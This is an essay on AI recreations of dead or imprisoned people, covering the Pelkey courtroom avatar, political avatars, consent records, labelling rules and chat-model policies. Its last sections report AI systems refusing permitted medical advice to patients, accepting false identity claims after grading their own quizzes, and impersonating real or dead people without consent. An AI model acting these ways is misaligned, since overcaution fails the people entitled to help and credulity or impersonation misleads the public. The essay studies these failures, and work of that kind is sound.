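Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey in a road-rage confrontation in Arizona in 2021. At the sentencing on 1 May 2025, after friends and relatives had spoken, Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, played a video in which an avatar of Pelkey explained that AI had recreated him and told Horcasitas, "I believe in forgiveness". KYMA's *Arizona Court of Appeals orders resentencing in road-rage case* (2026) reports that Wales wrote the words and her husband made the video.

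The family had asked for the maximum sentence. Judge Todd Lang noticed the difference and told them, "you allowed Chris to speak from his heart as you saw it," as Newsday reported. That Wales wrote something so unlike the family's own request is a good sign that she was trying to judge as her brother would have. It isn't conclusive, because a forgiving victim is also more sympathetic, and she told reporters "Our goal was to make the judge cry", according to PetaPixel's *Slain Man’s AI-Generated Avatar Delivered a First-of-its-Kind Victim Statement in Court* (2025). Lang imposed the maximum of ten and a half years, although prosecutors had asked for nine.

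Opinion was divided at first. Horcasitas's lawyer called the video "inauthentic" (FOX 10 Phoenix, *Chris Pelkey's AI-generated victim impact statement draws criticism*). The ethicist Derek Leben didn't question this family's intentions but asked whether families who did this later would be as faithful to the victim (ISPR, *Family creates AI video to depict Arizona man addressing his killer*, 2025). Maura Grossman, who studies AI in the courts, saw no major legal or ethical problem, partly because the video was shown to a judge rather than a jury (WBHM, *After an Arizona man was shot, an AI video of him*).

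On 30 September 2026 the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction but threw out the sentence. The state had argued that the video was reliable because Wales was close to her brother and believed he would have said these things. It added that the video matched a statement Pelkey had written, which his brother had read to the court. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026), the judges answered that the video presented Wales's imaginings as Pelkey's own thoughts and so "erases the interpretive distance" between them. They held that no disclaimer could cure this, partly because the avatar had called itself "a true representation" of Pelkey. *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer’s sentencing unfair* (Brown, 2026) notes that they did not object to the real footage of him in the same video.

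The state and the family reasonably replied that the video clearly credited the sister, according to Mealey's *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026). Lang's phrase "as you saw it" suggests that he understood this. But he also called the forgiveness "genuine" and "obvious", as if Pelkey had offered it. If an experienced judge can attribute the words to Pelkey while knowing that his sister wrote them, a crowd at a rally can do the same.

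Gault (2026) reports in *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge* that, if the ruling stands, Wales is willing to read the script in her own voice when Lang sentences Horcasitas again. She said that only the "delivery method" would change. That seems the right solution, because she can honestly say that her brother would have forgiven Horcasitas, and Horcasitas's lawyer can argue about how she knows. If a checker had asked her in 2025 what Pelkey had left in writing, they would have learned that the court could hear his own words.

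### Parties that bring back their leaders

Muthuvel Karunanidhi led the DMK, a party in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, for almost half a century and died in 2018. In January 2024, an avatar of him gave an eight-minute speech at the launch of a colleague's autobiography. It congratulated the author and praised the leadership of Karunanidhi's son M. K. Stalin, who headed the party and was the state's chief minister. Party workers reportedly supplied the script, and a company called Muonium built the avatar.

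Karunanidhi had called Stalin his political heir, so the praise was plausible. But Stalin became chief minister in 2021, and his father never saw him govern in that role. The avatar presented a father's hopes for his son as a favourable review of the son's work. Asking the family for permission would have offered little protection, because Stalin could have given it himself and stood to gain from the praise. Another son, M. K. Alagiri, might have answered differently. The DMK had expelled him in 2014, and after their father's death he claimed that the true loyalists were on his side.

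Indonesia's Golkar party went further the same month, when one of its deputy leaders posted a video in which Suharto, who died in 2008, urged people to vote for Golkar's candidates. Golkar had been Suharto's political machine throughout his three decades in power, so he might well have endorsed it. Critics were angry mainly because the party was using a dead dictator to win votes. Better evidence of his wishes wouldn't have answered them, because they were objecting on behalf of living voters and the people he had persecuted.

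A checker should ask a political party for the dead leader's own statements on the subject, then remove anything from the speech that depends on events after the death. This would have removed the judgment of the government from Karunanidhi's speech but left the affection for an old friend.

### Catherine's friends

In August 2023, 222 American adults read about Catherine, a fictional woman in her twenties who dies in a car crash. Her grieving friends consider paying a company to recreate her with AI from the texts, recordings and images she left. The participants rated how acceptable this would be, first without knowing what she wanted and then assuming her parents agreed. Finally, the researchers told some participants, chosen at random, that Catherine had agreed while she was alive, and told the rest that she had objected.

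| What participants knew | Acceptable | Neutral | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about her wishes | 11% | 12% | 77% |
| Her parents agreed | 27% | 16% | 57% |
| She had agreed | 58% | 17% | 25% |
| She had objected | 3% | 8% | 89% |

Permission from Catherine's parents made some difference, but her own made much more. Even with her agreement, a quarter of the participants found the recreation unacceptable. When they imagined being Catherine, 28% would have agreed to it and 59% would have refused. Only 17% would have agreed when they imagined being her parents.

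Every group learned something new at the last stage, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a yes from the effect of a no. The question about her parents also wasn't randomized. Everyone answered it second, and some may have changed their rating because they thought the researchers expected it. The story is about private comfort, and people might be stricter about a political speech, or more lenient about a murdered boy asking for gun laws. Many more people have used AI since 2023, so the percentages may have changed, but it would be surprising if the large gap between responses to her agreement and to her objection had disappeared.

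### Can anyone wrong the dead?

Many people feel uneasy when someone makes a dead person say new things. A commentary from Keio University raises the question of whether this unease is for the family, for consumers who may be misled, or for the dead themselves. The answer affects what a relative's permission can do. The family can consent if only they can be hurt, but if Catherine herself can be wronged, her parents can only report what she would have wanted.

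Joel Feinberg and George Pitcher argued in the 1980s that the dead can be wronged. While the singer was alive, she had an interest in what people would do with her name, just as she did in what her children would do with their lives. An advertisement she would have hated defeats that interest even though she never hears it. Thomas Nagel had earlier argued that a man whose friends betray him behind his back is worse off even if he never finds out.

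Epicurus would have objected that there is nobody left to harm. The singer, unlike a betrayed man, can't ever discover what was done. The timing is also a puzzle, because an advertisement in 2026 can't cause anything in the life of a woman who died in 2022. Pitcher replied that later events can make something true of an earlier time without causing anything then. If the world ended under the next president, the current one would already be the second to last. Similarly, the advertisement would make it true that the living singer's wish was going to fail. This answers the timing puzzle, but it won't convince anyone who thinks that harm must affect a person's experience.

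Ernest Partridge and James Stacey Taylor thought that the dead can't be harmed. Even if they are right, a fake speech can hurt a widow, mislead voters or lengthen a defendant's sentence. Partridge also argued that living people have an interest in a society that honours the wishes of the dead, because they will die too. Most of Catherine's judges didn't want to be recreated, and they may have been protecting themselves when they upheld her refusal.

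The hard case for this view is a secret refusal. Suppose the singer told only her husband that she never wanted to be cloned, and after her death he sells her voice to an insurer anyway. The public is happy, the children are paid and nobody else ever learns of the refusal. If only the living count, it is hard to say what he did wrong, beyond perhaps breaking a promise to someone who no longer exists. Most people would say he wronged her. That intuition isn't proof, but the chance that she might be wronged is enough reason for a checker to respect a clear refusal, since doing so usually means giving up little.

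In 2024, Cambridge researchers Tomasz Hollanek and Katarzyna Nowaczyk-Basińska argued that a service that recreates a person needs consent from both the "data donor", whose data it uses, and the "service interactant", who talks to the recreation. In one of their hypothetical cases, an ageing parent secretly pays for a twenty-year subscription to a chatbot of themselves. After the parent dies, one of the adult children ignores the chatbot and gets a stream of messages in the parent's voice. Another finds it exhausting but can't end the contract.

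Their rule works well for private chatbots but is harder to apply to public speech. The lawmakers who received the Shotline calls hadn't consented, and if they had a right to refuse, politicians could block messages that embarrass them. For a public message, it seems enough to warn people and let them leave or hang up. Horcasitas couldn't leave his own sentencing, which is another reason to be stricter there.

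The requirement for the donor's permission would have stopped the recreations of Isaak, Oliver and Pelkey, unless they had left permission that their families never mentioned. Some families will find that harsh, since people who died before the technology existed had no chance to agree to it. The rule still lets families quote the person or describe what the person believed. A relative's evidence is usually enough for that, but much less often enough to justify writing new first-person statements for the person.

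### When the people who knew her disagree

Suppose the singer's husband says yes and her daughter says no, and each is right 68% of the time. Their answers cancel out, leaving a 50% probability that the singer would agree. If both say yes and formed their views independently, the probability rises to about 82%. The checker should therefore ask them separately, before they agree on an answer.

Their reasons matter more than how many people are on each side. If the daughter has an email in which her mother refused to be "turned into a robot", that should outweigh the opinions of any number of cousins who think she would have been flattered. If nobody has anything better than an impression, the company should decline, and the husband can still play her real recordings.

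When a party and a family disagree, they tend to know different things about the person. Suppose the jailed leader dies in prison. Her party wants to clone her for the next election, and her sister objects. The party's officials probably know the leader's views on taxes better than the sister does. The sister may know that the leader hated being filmed and had begun to lose hope in the party, but the sister may also have voted for the other side all her life. The checker should rely on the party for political content and on the sister for personal wishes, and question each about its weak point.

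| Who is speaking | What to ask |
|---|---|
| A close relative | When did she talk about this, and who else was there? What would she have said that you disagree with? |
| A party or campaign | Where did she take this position? Which lines depend on events she never saw? Has the family seen the script? |
| A relative who objects | Did she refuse, or do you dislike the message? Would you object if it supported your side? |
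| Anyone who gains | What did you have in writing before you stood to gain? Who can confirm it and gets nothing? |

The last row applies to nearly everyone, because people who make the effort to voice someone almost always want a particular result. Wales wanted to influence a sentence, the Olivers want a change in the law, Stalin needed votes, and Pressbyrån sells newspapers. A checker who disqualified everyone with such an interest would have hardly anyone left to ask.

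It makes more sense to give relatives' and allies' claims less weight when they would gain from being believed, and more when they would lose. If the singer's husband stands to earn $200,000 from an offer and says she would have refused it, the company should believe him. If he says she would have loved the idea, it should ask her old manager, who knows which offers she turned down and earns nothing from this one.

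## Approving the words, labelling them and withdrawing consent

Even with permission to use a clone of the jailed leader's voice, somebody still has to find out which words she approved, for which audience and for how long.

### From exact words to open topics

The strictest form of approval is word for word. The lawyer takes the finished script into the prison, the leader reads and approves it, and the voice clone reads only that text. This is slow, and impossible if the guards confiscate papers, but it gives other people the least opportunity to add their own ideas. The approval lapses if anyone changes the text. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) apply a similar rule to published articles, where an editor's sign-off no longer counts if AI rewrites the article afterwards.

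She can also approve a speech through notes, as Khan apparently did for the speech his party captioned as "based on his notes". She chooses the points and someone else writes the sentences. The draft should go back to her if another visit is possible. Otherwise, the writers can at least mark every sentence that has no source in the notes. If 30 of 40 sentences have none, the label "from notes" overstates how much of the speech came from them.

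Approval by topic is even looser. The leader might allow speeches about pensions and prison conditions but not about who should run the party. A draft promising to raise pensions by 10% would fit the approved topics, even though she may never have made that promise. A list of topics works better if the writers may only repeat positions she has already taken in public.

A live avatar like Joaquin Oliver's composes its answers on the spot, so the leader could approve only its instructions and source material, and perhaps try it out with fifty questions. Suppose she would accept 99% of its answers. If supporters ask 200 questions and the errors are independent, the chance that she would accept every answer is

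0.99^200 ≈ 0.13

so there is an 87% chance that the avatar says at least one thing she would reject. Better software helps less than it seems to, because a popular avatar gets more questions. At 99.9% and 20,000 questions, it would still give about 20 answers she would reject.

Software that only chooses among approved answers is safer than software that writes its own. The USC Shoah Foundation filmed Holocaust survivors answering hundreds of questions each, and its software plays the clip that best fits what a visitor asks. A prisoner could approve forty written answers for an avatar, which would reply "She hasn't answered that" to everything else. The software could still pick the wrong answer. She might have approved "Yes, I support them" as an answer about striking bus drivers, and it would be disastrous as a reply to a question about an armed group. Each answer should therefore name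 its subject, as in "I support the bus drivers."

### A sample record

Someone who wasn't involved may have to work out months later what a prisoner agreed to. In an invented example, Davit Oru, the president of a bus drivers' union, has been in prison since June and wants his members to hear a statement about a pay dispute. No court has forbidden him to speak, so a written record is unlikely to be used against him, though one might have been used against Bolsonaro.

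| Approval of 12 November 2026 | |
|---|---|
| Person | Davit Oru, Northgate Prison |
| Representative | Lena Marsh, his lawyer, who visited him that day |
| Text | The attached 380 words. Oru read them, changed two sentences and initialled each page |
| Form | Voice clone, sound only |
| Audience | Union members, at meetings and on the union's website |
| Language | English. Printed translations allowed once Marsh has had a translator check them |
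| Changes | The union may cut whole sentences but add nothing. Paragraph four must stay complete |
| Excluded | Fundraising, and support for any party or candidate |
| Starts | 21 November 2026 |
| Ends | When the dispute ends, or on his release or death, whichever comes first |
| If Marsh can't see him for 30 days | The union may keep playing the full text, but make no new cuts or translations |
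| Who can cancel | Oru, Marsh or his sister Irena, each acting alone |

The union should store the text with the record, because a description such as "a statement about pay" could fit many different texts. A hash of the text would reveal any later change, even to a comma.

The union first asks for a Polish version. The record covers a printed translation that a translator has checked for Marsh, but not a clone of Oru speaking Polish. Members might think Oru speaks the language, and if he doesn't, he couldn't check the recording himself. The union would need to ask Oru for his consent to the recording.

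The union then asks for a 40-second version to send to members' phones. The record allows this if the union removes only whole sentences and keeps all of paragraph four, which reads: "Some of you want to damage buses at the depot. I understand why. Don't do it." The first condition alone would let the union cut the last sentence. Oru would then seem to sympathise with sabotage, even though he had approved every remaining word.

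The third request comes from a council candidate who wants an advertisement to include one sentence in which Oru thanks her for visiting the picket line. The words are his, and he may well hope she wins, but the record excludes support for candidates and limits the audience to union members. Marsh would have to ask him about the advertisement itself.

### What different labels tell the audience

| Label | What the audience learns | What it still doesn't know |
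|---|---|---|
| "Made with AI" | Software produced the sound or picture | Whether the person agreed, and who wrote the words |
| "Based on his notes" | He supplied some of the content | How much others added, and whether he saw the result |
| "Text approved by her lawyer on 12 November" | A lawyer accepted these words on a known date | Whether she saw them herself |
| "Imagined by his family" | The family invented the words | What evidence they had of his views |

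A "Made with AI" label is accurate on both a forgery and a speech a leader wrote herself, so the disclaimer on the Bolsonaro avatar didn't show whether he had consented.

The lawyer's label sounds the most official, but it can hide that nobody asked the client. Oru's recording could begin: "This is a synthetic voice. Davit Oru approved these words on 12 November, according to his lawyer." That takes less than ten seconds to say and makes clear that the lawyer is vouching for Oru's approval. Listeners can also tell from the date that he may not have known about later events.

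The label "Imagined by his family" accurately identifies the author, but in a video the man still seems to be the one saying "I". No disclaimer could solve that problem in the Pelkey case.

### Do labels change what people believe?

Labels seem to help, but they don't remove a fake's influence. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) ran three experiments, one of them with 275 Americans, for *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*. Some participants watched a deepfake of a fictional official admitting to taking a bribe, with or without a warning that the video was fake. A control group watched a version in which the noise of a slot machine drowned out the admission. Everyone then rated his guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty).

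The average rating was −0.29 in the control group, 2.14 for the deepfake without a warning and 0.62 with the specific warning. The deepfake raised the rating by 2.43 points without the warning and 0.91 with it, so more than a third of its effect remained. The video influenced even people who believed the warning. Each group had only 34 to 48 people, and Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that some participants may have treated the video as part of the story they had been asked to judge.

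Some participants saw the warning on a real video of an actor making the same admission. On average, they rated guilt at 1.29, compared with 2.18 among people who saw it without a warning. A wrong label could therefore hurt a prisoner who smuggled out a genuine recording.

*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026), a larger British experiment, supports the main finding. Its 1,250 participants read about a fictional hit-and-run crash, and most then watched a deepfake witness name a local politician as the driver. A warning that the video was probably fake lowered viewers' ratings of the politician's guilt, but the ratings stayed higher than those of people who had never seen it.

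The label's wording matters too. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) showed misleading AI images to 7,579 Americans in two experiments in 2023. In the first, an "AI-generated" label reduced belief in the post's claims by 0.14 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers vary), and a "manipulated" label reduced it by 0.27. The "AI-generated" label did not clearly change whether people said they would share the post. "Manipulated" may suit a forgery, but it would be unfair to Oru, whose words are genuine even though the voice is synthetic.

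For written arguments, a label may not affect persuasion at all. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about policies such as paying college athletes. Participants were told that an expert AI had written the message, that a human expert had, or nothing about the author. On average, the messages moved support by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The difference between the AI label and no label was about 0.1 points, indistinguishable from zero. The data are from 2024, few people had firm views on the topics, and calling the AI an "expert" may have made its messages more persuasive. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), a survey experiment with British adults, labels made text seem less accurate but had limited effects beyond that.

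If Oru approved his statement, the label doesn't need to make it less persuasive. It should help members understand that the voice is synthetic and the words are his. None of these experiments tested whether a label does this. Someone could play the same speech to several groups, varying which of the four labels in the table it carries, then ask each group who wrote it and whether the speaker had agreed to it. Until someone does, we are guessing that listeners learn more from "approved by her lawyer" than from "made with AI".

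### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required deployers to disclose that a deepfake is artificial. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system professionally, such as a party whose press office runs the voice software. If the party hires an agency and lets it decide whether and how to use AI, the agency is the deployer. Purely personal use is exempt.

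Consent doesn't remove the duty to label a deepfake. The European Commission's guidelines count a realistic avatar of a chief executive congratulating staff as a deepfake, although the executive has presumably agreed to it, and they also count replicas of dead actors. The duty can apply outside Europe too, because posting a deepfake on the open internet can count as distributing it in the EU. The leader's party would have trouble arguing that it never expected her exiled supporters in Berlin to watch. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority to interpret the law.

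The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) describes one way to comply. A video carries a visible "AI" mark from the start, and a sound recording opens with a short spoken disclaimer. The code is voluntary, and the Commission says about 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July. Its drafters acknowledge that the label indicates artificial origin rather than trustworthiness, and that labelling exempts nobody from other laws on consent. Those laws include data-protection law for living people and national rights over a person's image or voice.

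The rule for text is different. A deployer must disclose AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has properly reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The reviewer doesn't have to be the person whose name is on the text. A party editor could check the facts in a statement "by" the leader and publish it without an AI label, even if the leader had never seen it.

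Legislators delayed only one of the relevant duties in Article 50, the requirement that AI providers mark their systems' output in a form that software can detect. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply, and that deadline has passed. The deployers' duty to label began in August without delay, as the law firm DLA Piper (2026) points out. Deepfakes made before 2 August don't need labels, so an old unlabelled clone of the leader can still circulate. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies.

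The same regulation bans AI systems that make realistic intimate images of people without their consent, also from 2 December. Its preamble calls for safeguards that allow "reliable collection and demonstration of consent" when a system is intended to make such images. Article 50 contains no similar provision for checking consent before a party publishes a political speech in a prisoner's voice.

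China has required both visible labels and hidden metadata on synthetic media since September 2025. Those rules, too, are mainly about artificial origin.

### What provenance metadata can show

Provenance metadata is a record of a file's history that is attached to the file. The best-known standard comes from C2PA, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. The software that makes a recording notes what produced it and when, and adds a digital signature. A broadcaster can then check whose key signed the recording and whether anyone has altered it since.

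Provenance information doesn't show consent. The European Commission defines it as a record of where content came from, how and when someone made it, and what processing it went through. A forger who cloned a leader's voice on a respectable commercial service could get a file with valid metadata.

Metadata is also easy to lose. Some platforms strip it from uploads, and it is lost when someone films a screen with a phone. Under the code, providers should also add an invisible watermark, which is part of the sound or picture and should survive more copying. But the watermark mainly helps people detect that AI made the recording, which the leader's supporters may already know.

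The union could add a line to the metadata stating that Oru approved the text. The signature would then prove who made that claim, but not that the claim was true. A more useful option would be for Marsh to listen to the finished recording and sign it with her own key. Anyone could then check that the version on a member's phone is the one she heard. Members would still have to trust her. If agreeing could endanger the prisoner, her name and the date of her visit shouldn't be included in every copy.

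### Who can stop it

Oru needs a visit from Marsh to approve a new statement, but he should be able to stop an old one through anyone he trusts, so any of the three people in the record can cancel alone. A mistaken stop usually delays a broadcast by a few days, but nobody can fully undo a mistaken broadcast, so the union should stop as soon as it gets the message and check afterwards. If an opponent impersonated Irena, a call to her usual number would reveal it.

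EU data-protection law similarly requires that when a company relies on a living person's consent to use their personal data, withdrawing that consent must be as easy as giving it. Withdrawal doesn't make earlier use unlawful. A cancellation button behind a login doesn't meet that standard for a man without internet access, so the company should let the people he named withdraw consent for him by phone.

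When Oru is released, Marsh's authority to approve words for him should end the same day, even if he is happy with everything she did. The company should send him every text and recording published in his voice, and delete the clone unless he wants to keep it and passes a live consent check. He may want to disown a statement he approved in prison because he had no better choice.

An heir's legal power to stop further use depends on where Oru lived, and in many places the heir has none. A company can still honour a close relative's request to stop, unless Oru left a standing instruction to continue. It should be much more reluctant to let a relative extend what Oru permitted. If he approved one statement about pay, his daughter might reasonably withdraw that approval after his death, but she couldn't use it to justify a weekly broadcast.

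### What a withdrawal can reach

After a withdrawal, the company can disable and delete the clone, and the union can cancel broadcasts, take down the recording and ask platforms to remove copies. But nobody can recall a file from a member's phone or reverse a strike vote. Oru's old interviews would also stay online, and somebody else could build a new clone from them.

Marsh's C2PA signature wouldn't show that Oru had changed his mind either. It would still match the recording, because it shows only that the file is the one she signed. The union should therefore include a short web link in the label to a page that gives the statement's current status. If the union deletes everything instead, someone who finds a copy next year can't learn that Oru withdrew the statement.

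### When contact stops or the person dies

Losing contact should affect loose permissions sooner than strict ones. Oru knew every word of his statement, so the union can keep playing it for a while after visits stop. But if the company makes a new offer he hasn't heard about, even the approved text may mislead members about what he wants, so the union should say when he last saw the text or stop using it. Permission based on notes or topics should pause as soon as the writers need to respond to something he may not know about. A live avatar should stop as soon as contact is lost, because every answer it gives is new.

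If Oru dies, all new use should stop until someone establishes who can decide. In many legal systems a lawyer's authority to act for a client ends when the client dies, so Marsh couldn't keep approving cuts and translations on that authority. Oru's statement can stay on the union's website as a record of what he said, with the dates of his approval and his death beside it. Without those dates, a member could hear Oru discussing the strike and assume he was alive. That would be cruel to his family and could help a prison that hadn't yet admitted he was dead.

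## What a chat model should do with a claim it cannot check

Few people who ask a chat model to speak for someone have a record like Davit Oru's. Even with such a record, the model usually couldn't call Lena Marsh to ask whether she wrote any of it.

### What the model has to go on

A language model may have written an uploaded letter. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) points out that public figures leave a large body of text, which can make their style easier to copy than an ordinary person's. A letter that sounds exactly like the jailed leader is therefore poor evidence that she wrote it. Image software can probably imitate her handwriting too.

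Models may also give official-looking material too much weight. In *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026), seven of the eight models tested changed 45% to 88% of the trivia answers they had first got right when a note attributed a wrong answer to a "verified source". Judging a prison letter is very different from answering trivia, but a model could make the same mistake with a lawyer's letterhead, or with a web page that the requester put up last week.

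Testing the requester doesn't verify the claim. In *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*, Abbas and Xu (2026) told five chat models that they were talking to one of their developers, and all five rejected the bare claim. The researchers then asked for a quiz to settle the matter. Claude refused because it had nothing to check the answers against. ChatGPT set questions but maintained that good answers would show knowledge, not identity. Qwen, Mistral and Llama each wrote a quiz, marked it themselves and accepted the false claim. Similarly, a volunteer who can name the leader's first school may have read her biography. Even if he knows her, he could be lying about what she agreed to.

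With web search, the model can check the public parts of his story: whether she is in prison, whether a court has barred her from speaking, and whether the lawyer exists. It can also find the law firm's number for somebody else to ring. Search won't reveal what she said in the visiting room. The model also may not search when a user supplies a letter and asks for a speech, because that isn't obviously a question. *An update on our election safeguards* (Anthropic, April 2026) reported that two Claude models searched the web for 92% and 95% of more than 600 prompts about the US midterms, but those were questions such as who is running.

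Verifying the identity of the operator, the business that runs the service, helps with a different part of the problem. If the operator is a newspaper, the model has some reason to think that an editor will see the text. Anthropic already gives some verified life-science professionals access to Claude with more permissive safeguards for biology, according to a note on its *U.S. elections readiness* page. But confirming someone's profession is much easier than confirming that a prisoner lets them speak for her.

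The operator could also pass on the result of a person's check. Abbas and Xu recommend storing a user's role together with who confirmed it, how firmly, and when the confirmation expires, in fields that nothing written in the chat can change. The operator could store permission for one text and one date in the same way.

A human reviewer can call the lawyer, so passing a difficult request to one is often the most useful thing a model can do. The model's summary should separate what the volunteer claimed from what anyone has confirmed. If the model writes "authorized by the leader" because the volunteer said so, the reviewer may think the authorization has been confirmed.

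### How models have handled impersonation

Models are good at imitating public figures. *Large Language Models can impersonate politicians and other public figures* (Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues, 2024) compared AI answers with real ones from Question Time, a BBC programme on which politicians, journalists and others answer an audience. The study collected 520 audience questions, according to PsyPost's *Voters find AI-generated debate answers more authentic than real political speech*. The models impersonated 112 public figures, and people rated the imitations as more authentic, coherent and relevant than the real answers, according to 404 Media's *Scientists Asked AI to Impersonate 112 Public Figures*. The real panellists were speaking live, which presumably made their answers less coherent. A volunteer's invented speech would have the same advantage over anything the leader could say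 on a bad prison phone line.

Chat models differ in whether they will impersonate someone. In *Dead Men Tell No Tales*, van Kempen, Jarin and Georgiou (2025) set up six accounts across two chatbots, ChatGPT and Replika, and told the chatbot on each account that it belonged to a friend who had died. They asked the chatbot to pretend to be the friend "so I will feel better", without claiming that the friend had consented. ChatGPT declined and Replika agreed. The researchers call these results preliminary.

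Cole (2026) reports in *'No One Is Like This'* that Meta's chatbot Muse sexted with a user while playing real people. The user, Vanniall, wanted to see whether the chatbot would stop a fan scenario that pushed boundaries, and found that it encouraged her.

The results of Anthropic's election tests from April 2026 look much better. Anthropic paired 300 harmful requests with 300 legitimate ones, such as writing campaign material, and counted both wrong refusals and wrong acceptances. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to 100% of the requests and Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%. In longer simulated conversations about covert influence campaigns, the figures fell to 94% and 90%. Anthropic gives no separate figure for impersonation, so a model could do well overall and still handle the volunteer badly.

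The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Attack of the Voice Clones* (2024) ran 240 tests on six voice-cloning tools, using false statements in politicians' voices. The tools produced convincing clones in 80% of the tests. Michigan Public (2024) reported that ElevenLabs blocked the American and British politicians but cloned the continental European ones. The tools may have improved since, but a block that depends on recognising famous voices will tend to miss leaders of smaller countries.

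None of these studies reports how a model responds when asked to voice a prisoner or an exile, or how its answer changes when the requester says that the person agreed. Researchers could test this with few resources by sending the same request with no mention of consent, with a bare claim of consent, with an uploaded letter, and with confirmation from the operator. A good model should change its answer most when the operator confirms consent. If a letter changes the answer just as much, people without consent will learn to attach forged ones.

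### Four policies for the same hundred requests

Suppose 100 people ask a model for a first-person speech by a prisoner, 80 with permission and 20 without. As in the earlier calculation, 60% of those with permission and 10% of those without it can produce a letter.

| Policy | Genuine requesters who get the speech | False requesters who get it | Who bears the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse without proof | 0 of 80 | 0 of 20 | Prisoners who agreed, and their supporters |
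| Accept the requester's word | 80 of 80 | 20 of 20 | Prisoners who didn't agree, and anyone who believes the speech |
| Ask for evidence in proportion to the harm, here a letter | 48 of 80 | 2 of 20 | Mostly prisoners who can't get a letter out |
| Help in a form that is honest either way | None, but all 80 get other help | None, but all 20 get other help | Prisoners who agreed and wanted to speak as "I" |

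The best argument for refusing is that no requester can get around the rule by being persuasive. That protection has some value, since an absent person can't complain about a fake. But a chat model working alone can't receive real proof, which is why the first row has a zero for genuine requesters. Under the same rule, the model would refuse a family that wants help with a funeral reading.

A word processor doesn't check its user's claims, and a chat model that worked the same way would mostly be helping honest people. When a requester does lie, the liar is to blame, but someone else suffers for it. van Kempen and colleagues mention a chatbot that impersonated Jennifer Crecente, a murdered young woman, on Character.AI, a service for talking to invented and real characters. Nobody had consented, and it took a public outcry for the company to acknowledge that the chatbot broke its rules.

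In practice, models seem to mix these two policies, depending on how the person sounds. Gringras (2026), in *IatroBench*, gave models the same medical cases twice, once as a patient's question and once as a doctor's. In one case, the patient had ten days of alprazolam left, their psychiatrist had retired, and the wait for a new one was six weeks. Stopping the drug suddenly can cause seizures. Claude Opus refused to give the patient a tapering schedule in all five graded answers, but gave one to a psychiatrist with the same case in all five. Across five models, where safety training conflicted with medical need, the share of key advice given was an estimated 13.1 percentage points lower for patients than for doctors.

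The two versions also differed in wording and some clinical details, so the claim to be a doctor may explain only part of the gap. Still, the models couldn't check that claim, and the gap hurt people who truthfully said they were patients. A model that decides the same way whether to voice an absent person will help a party's press office, which knows how to phrase a request, and turn away a prisoner's mother who doesn't.

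Under the earlier formula, the model should ask for evidence in proportion to the harm, which means none from a pupil and a great deal from a campaign. This policy depends on the letter being hard to fake. If image software lets 60% of the false requesters produce one, 12 of the 20 get the speech instead of 2. Honest and dishonest requesters would then be equally likely to have a letter, so it would be worthless as evidence, but the model would still turn away 32 honest people for not having one. The policy works much better when somebody outside the chat can confirm the document.

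Under the fourth policy, the model doesn't have to decide whether the volunteer is lying. In *TrustMI*, Lasnier, Froger and colleagues (2026) treat a model as trusting a user when it acts on a claim it can't verify. They built 2,000 example conversations, each with two replies. Both replies had to complete the request, but only one relied on the user's claim. They write that "distrust, in our formulation, is not refusal". The model can give the volunteer something useful for Saturday without relying on his word that she agreed.

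The fourth policy gives a prisoner who did authorize a speech less than she asked for, and it can be patronising when the risk is tiny. A chat model should therefore write in the first person when little could go wrong, when she will correct the text before anyone else sees it, or when someone outside the chat has confirmed her permission. Otherwise the fourth policy seems the best default.

### Help that is honest whether or not the claim is true

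If somebody can still take papers to the leader, the model can write a draft for her to approve. The heading could be "Draft for her approval. She has not seen this." The model should leave gaps for details only she knows, such as "[Has she heard about the new pension offer? If not, cut this paragraph.]" These gaps remind the lawyer what to ask and make the draft awkward to read from a stage. If nobody can reach her before the rally, calling the text a draft for her approval would be misleading, and the model should suggest something else.

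If the campaign speaks in its own name, nobody needs to confirm what the leader said during a prison visit. The campaign could say, "She has been in prison since March. We believe she would want you to vote, and these are our reasons." That is true whatever the leader told her lawyer, provided that the campaign believes it. It also makes the party responsible for its own claims. The volunteer may find this less stirring than a speech in the leader's voice, though a good speech about a prisoner can be very stirring.

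The model can also collect things she has already said. It should copy each quotation from a document or page that the volunteer can open, because models sometimes misquote from memory. It should put the date in the sentence that introduces the quotation, so that anyone reading it aloud also reads the date. Selective quotation can still mislead, so if the volunteer wants only her old remarks in favour of strikes, the model should add what she said against them or tell him that the selection is one-sided.

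Finally, the model can imagine what she might say, with a label that names who is imagining it. This suits a play or a classroom. It is the weakest choice for a rally, because the Arizona judges reasonably decided that no disclaimer could fix the Pelkey video. "She might tell you that prison hasn't changed her mind" is safer than "Prison hasn't changed my mind", since a listener who misses the label still hears that someone is guessing.

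### If the requester deletes the label

The volunteer can remove a heading in a second, and the model cannot detect the change. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) observes that AI-made material in public has no owner, no enforcement point and no record. If the model supplies a finished speech and relies on the heading to prevent misuse, a dishonest volunteer can still use the speech as he intended.

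The model does still control how much risk its help adds:

added risk = (chance of a false statement with the help − chance without it) × harm

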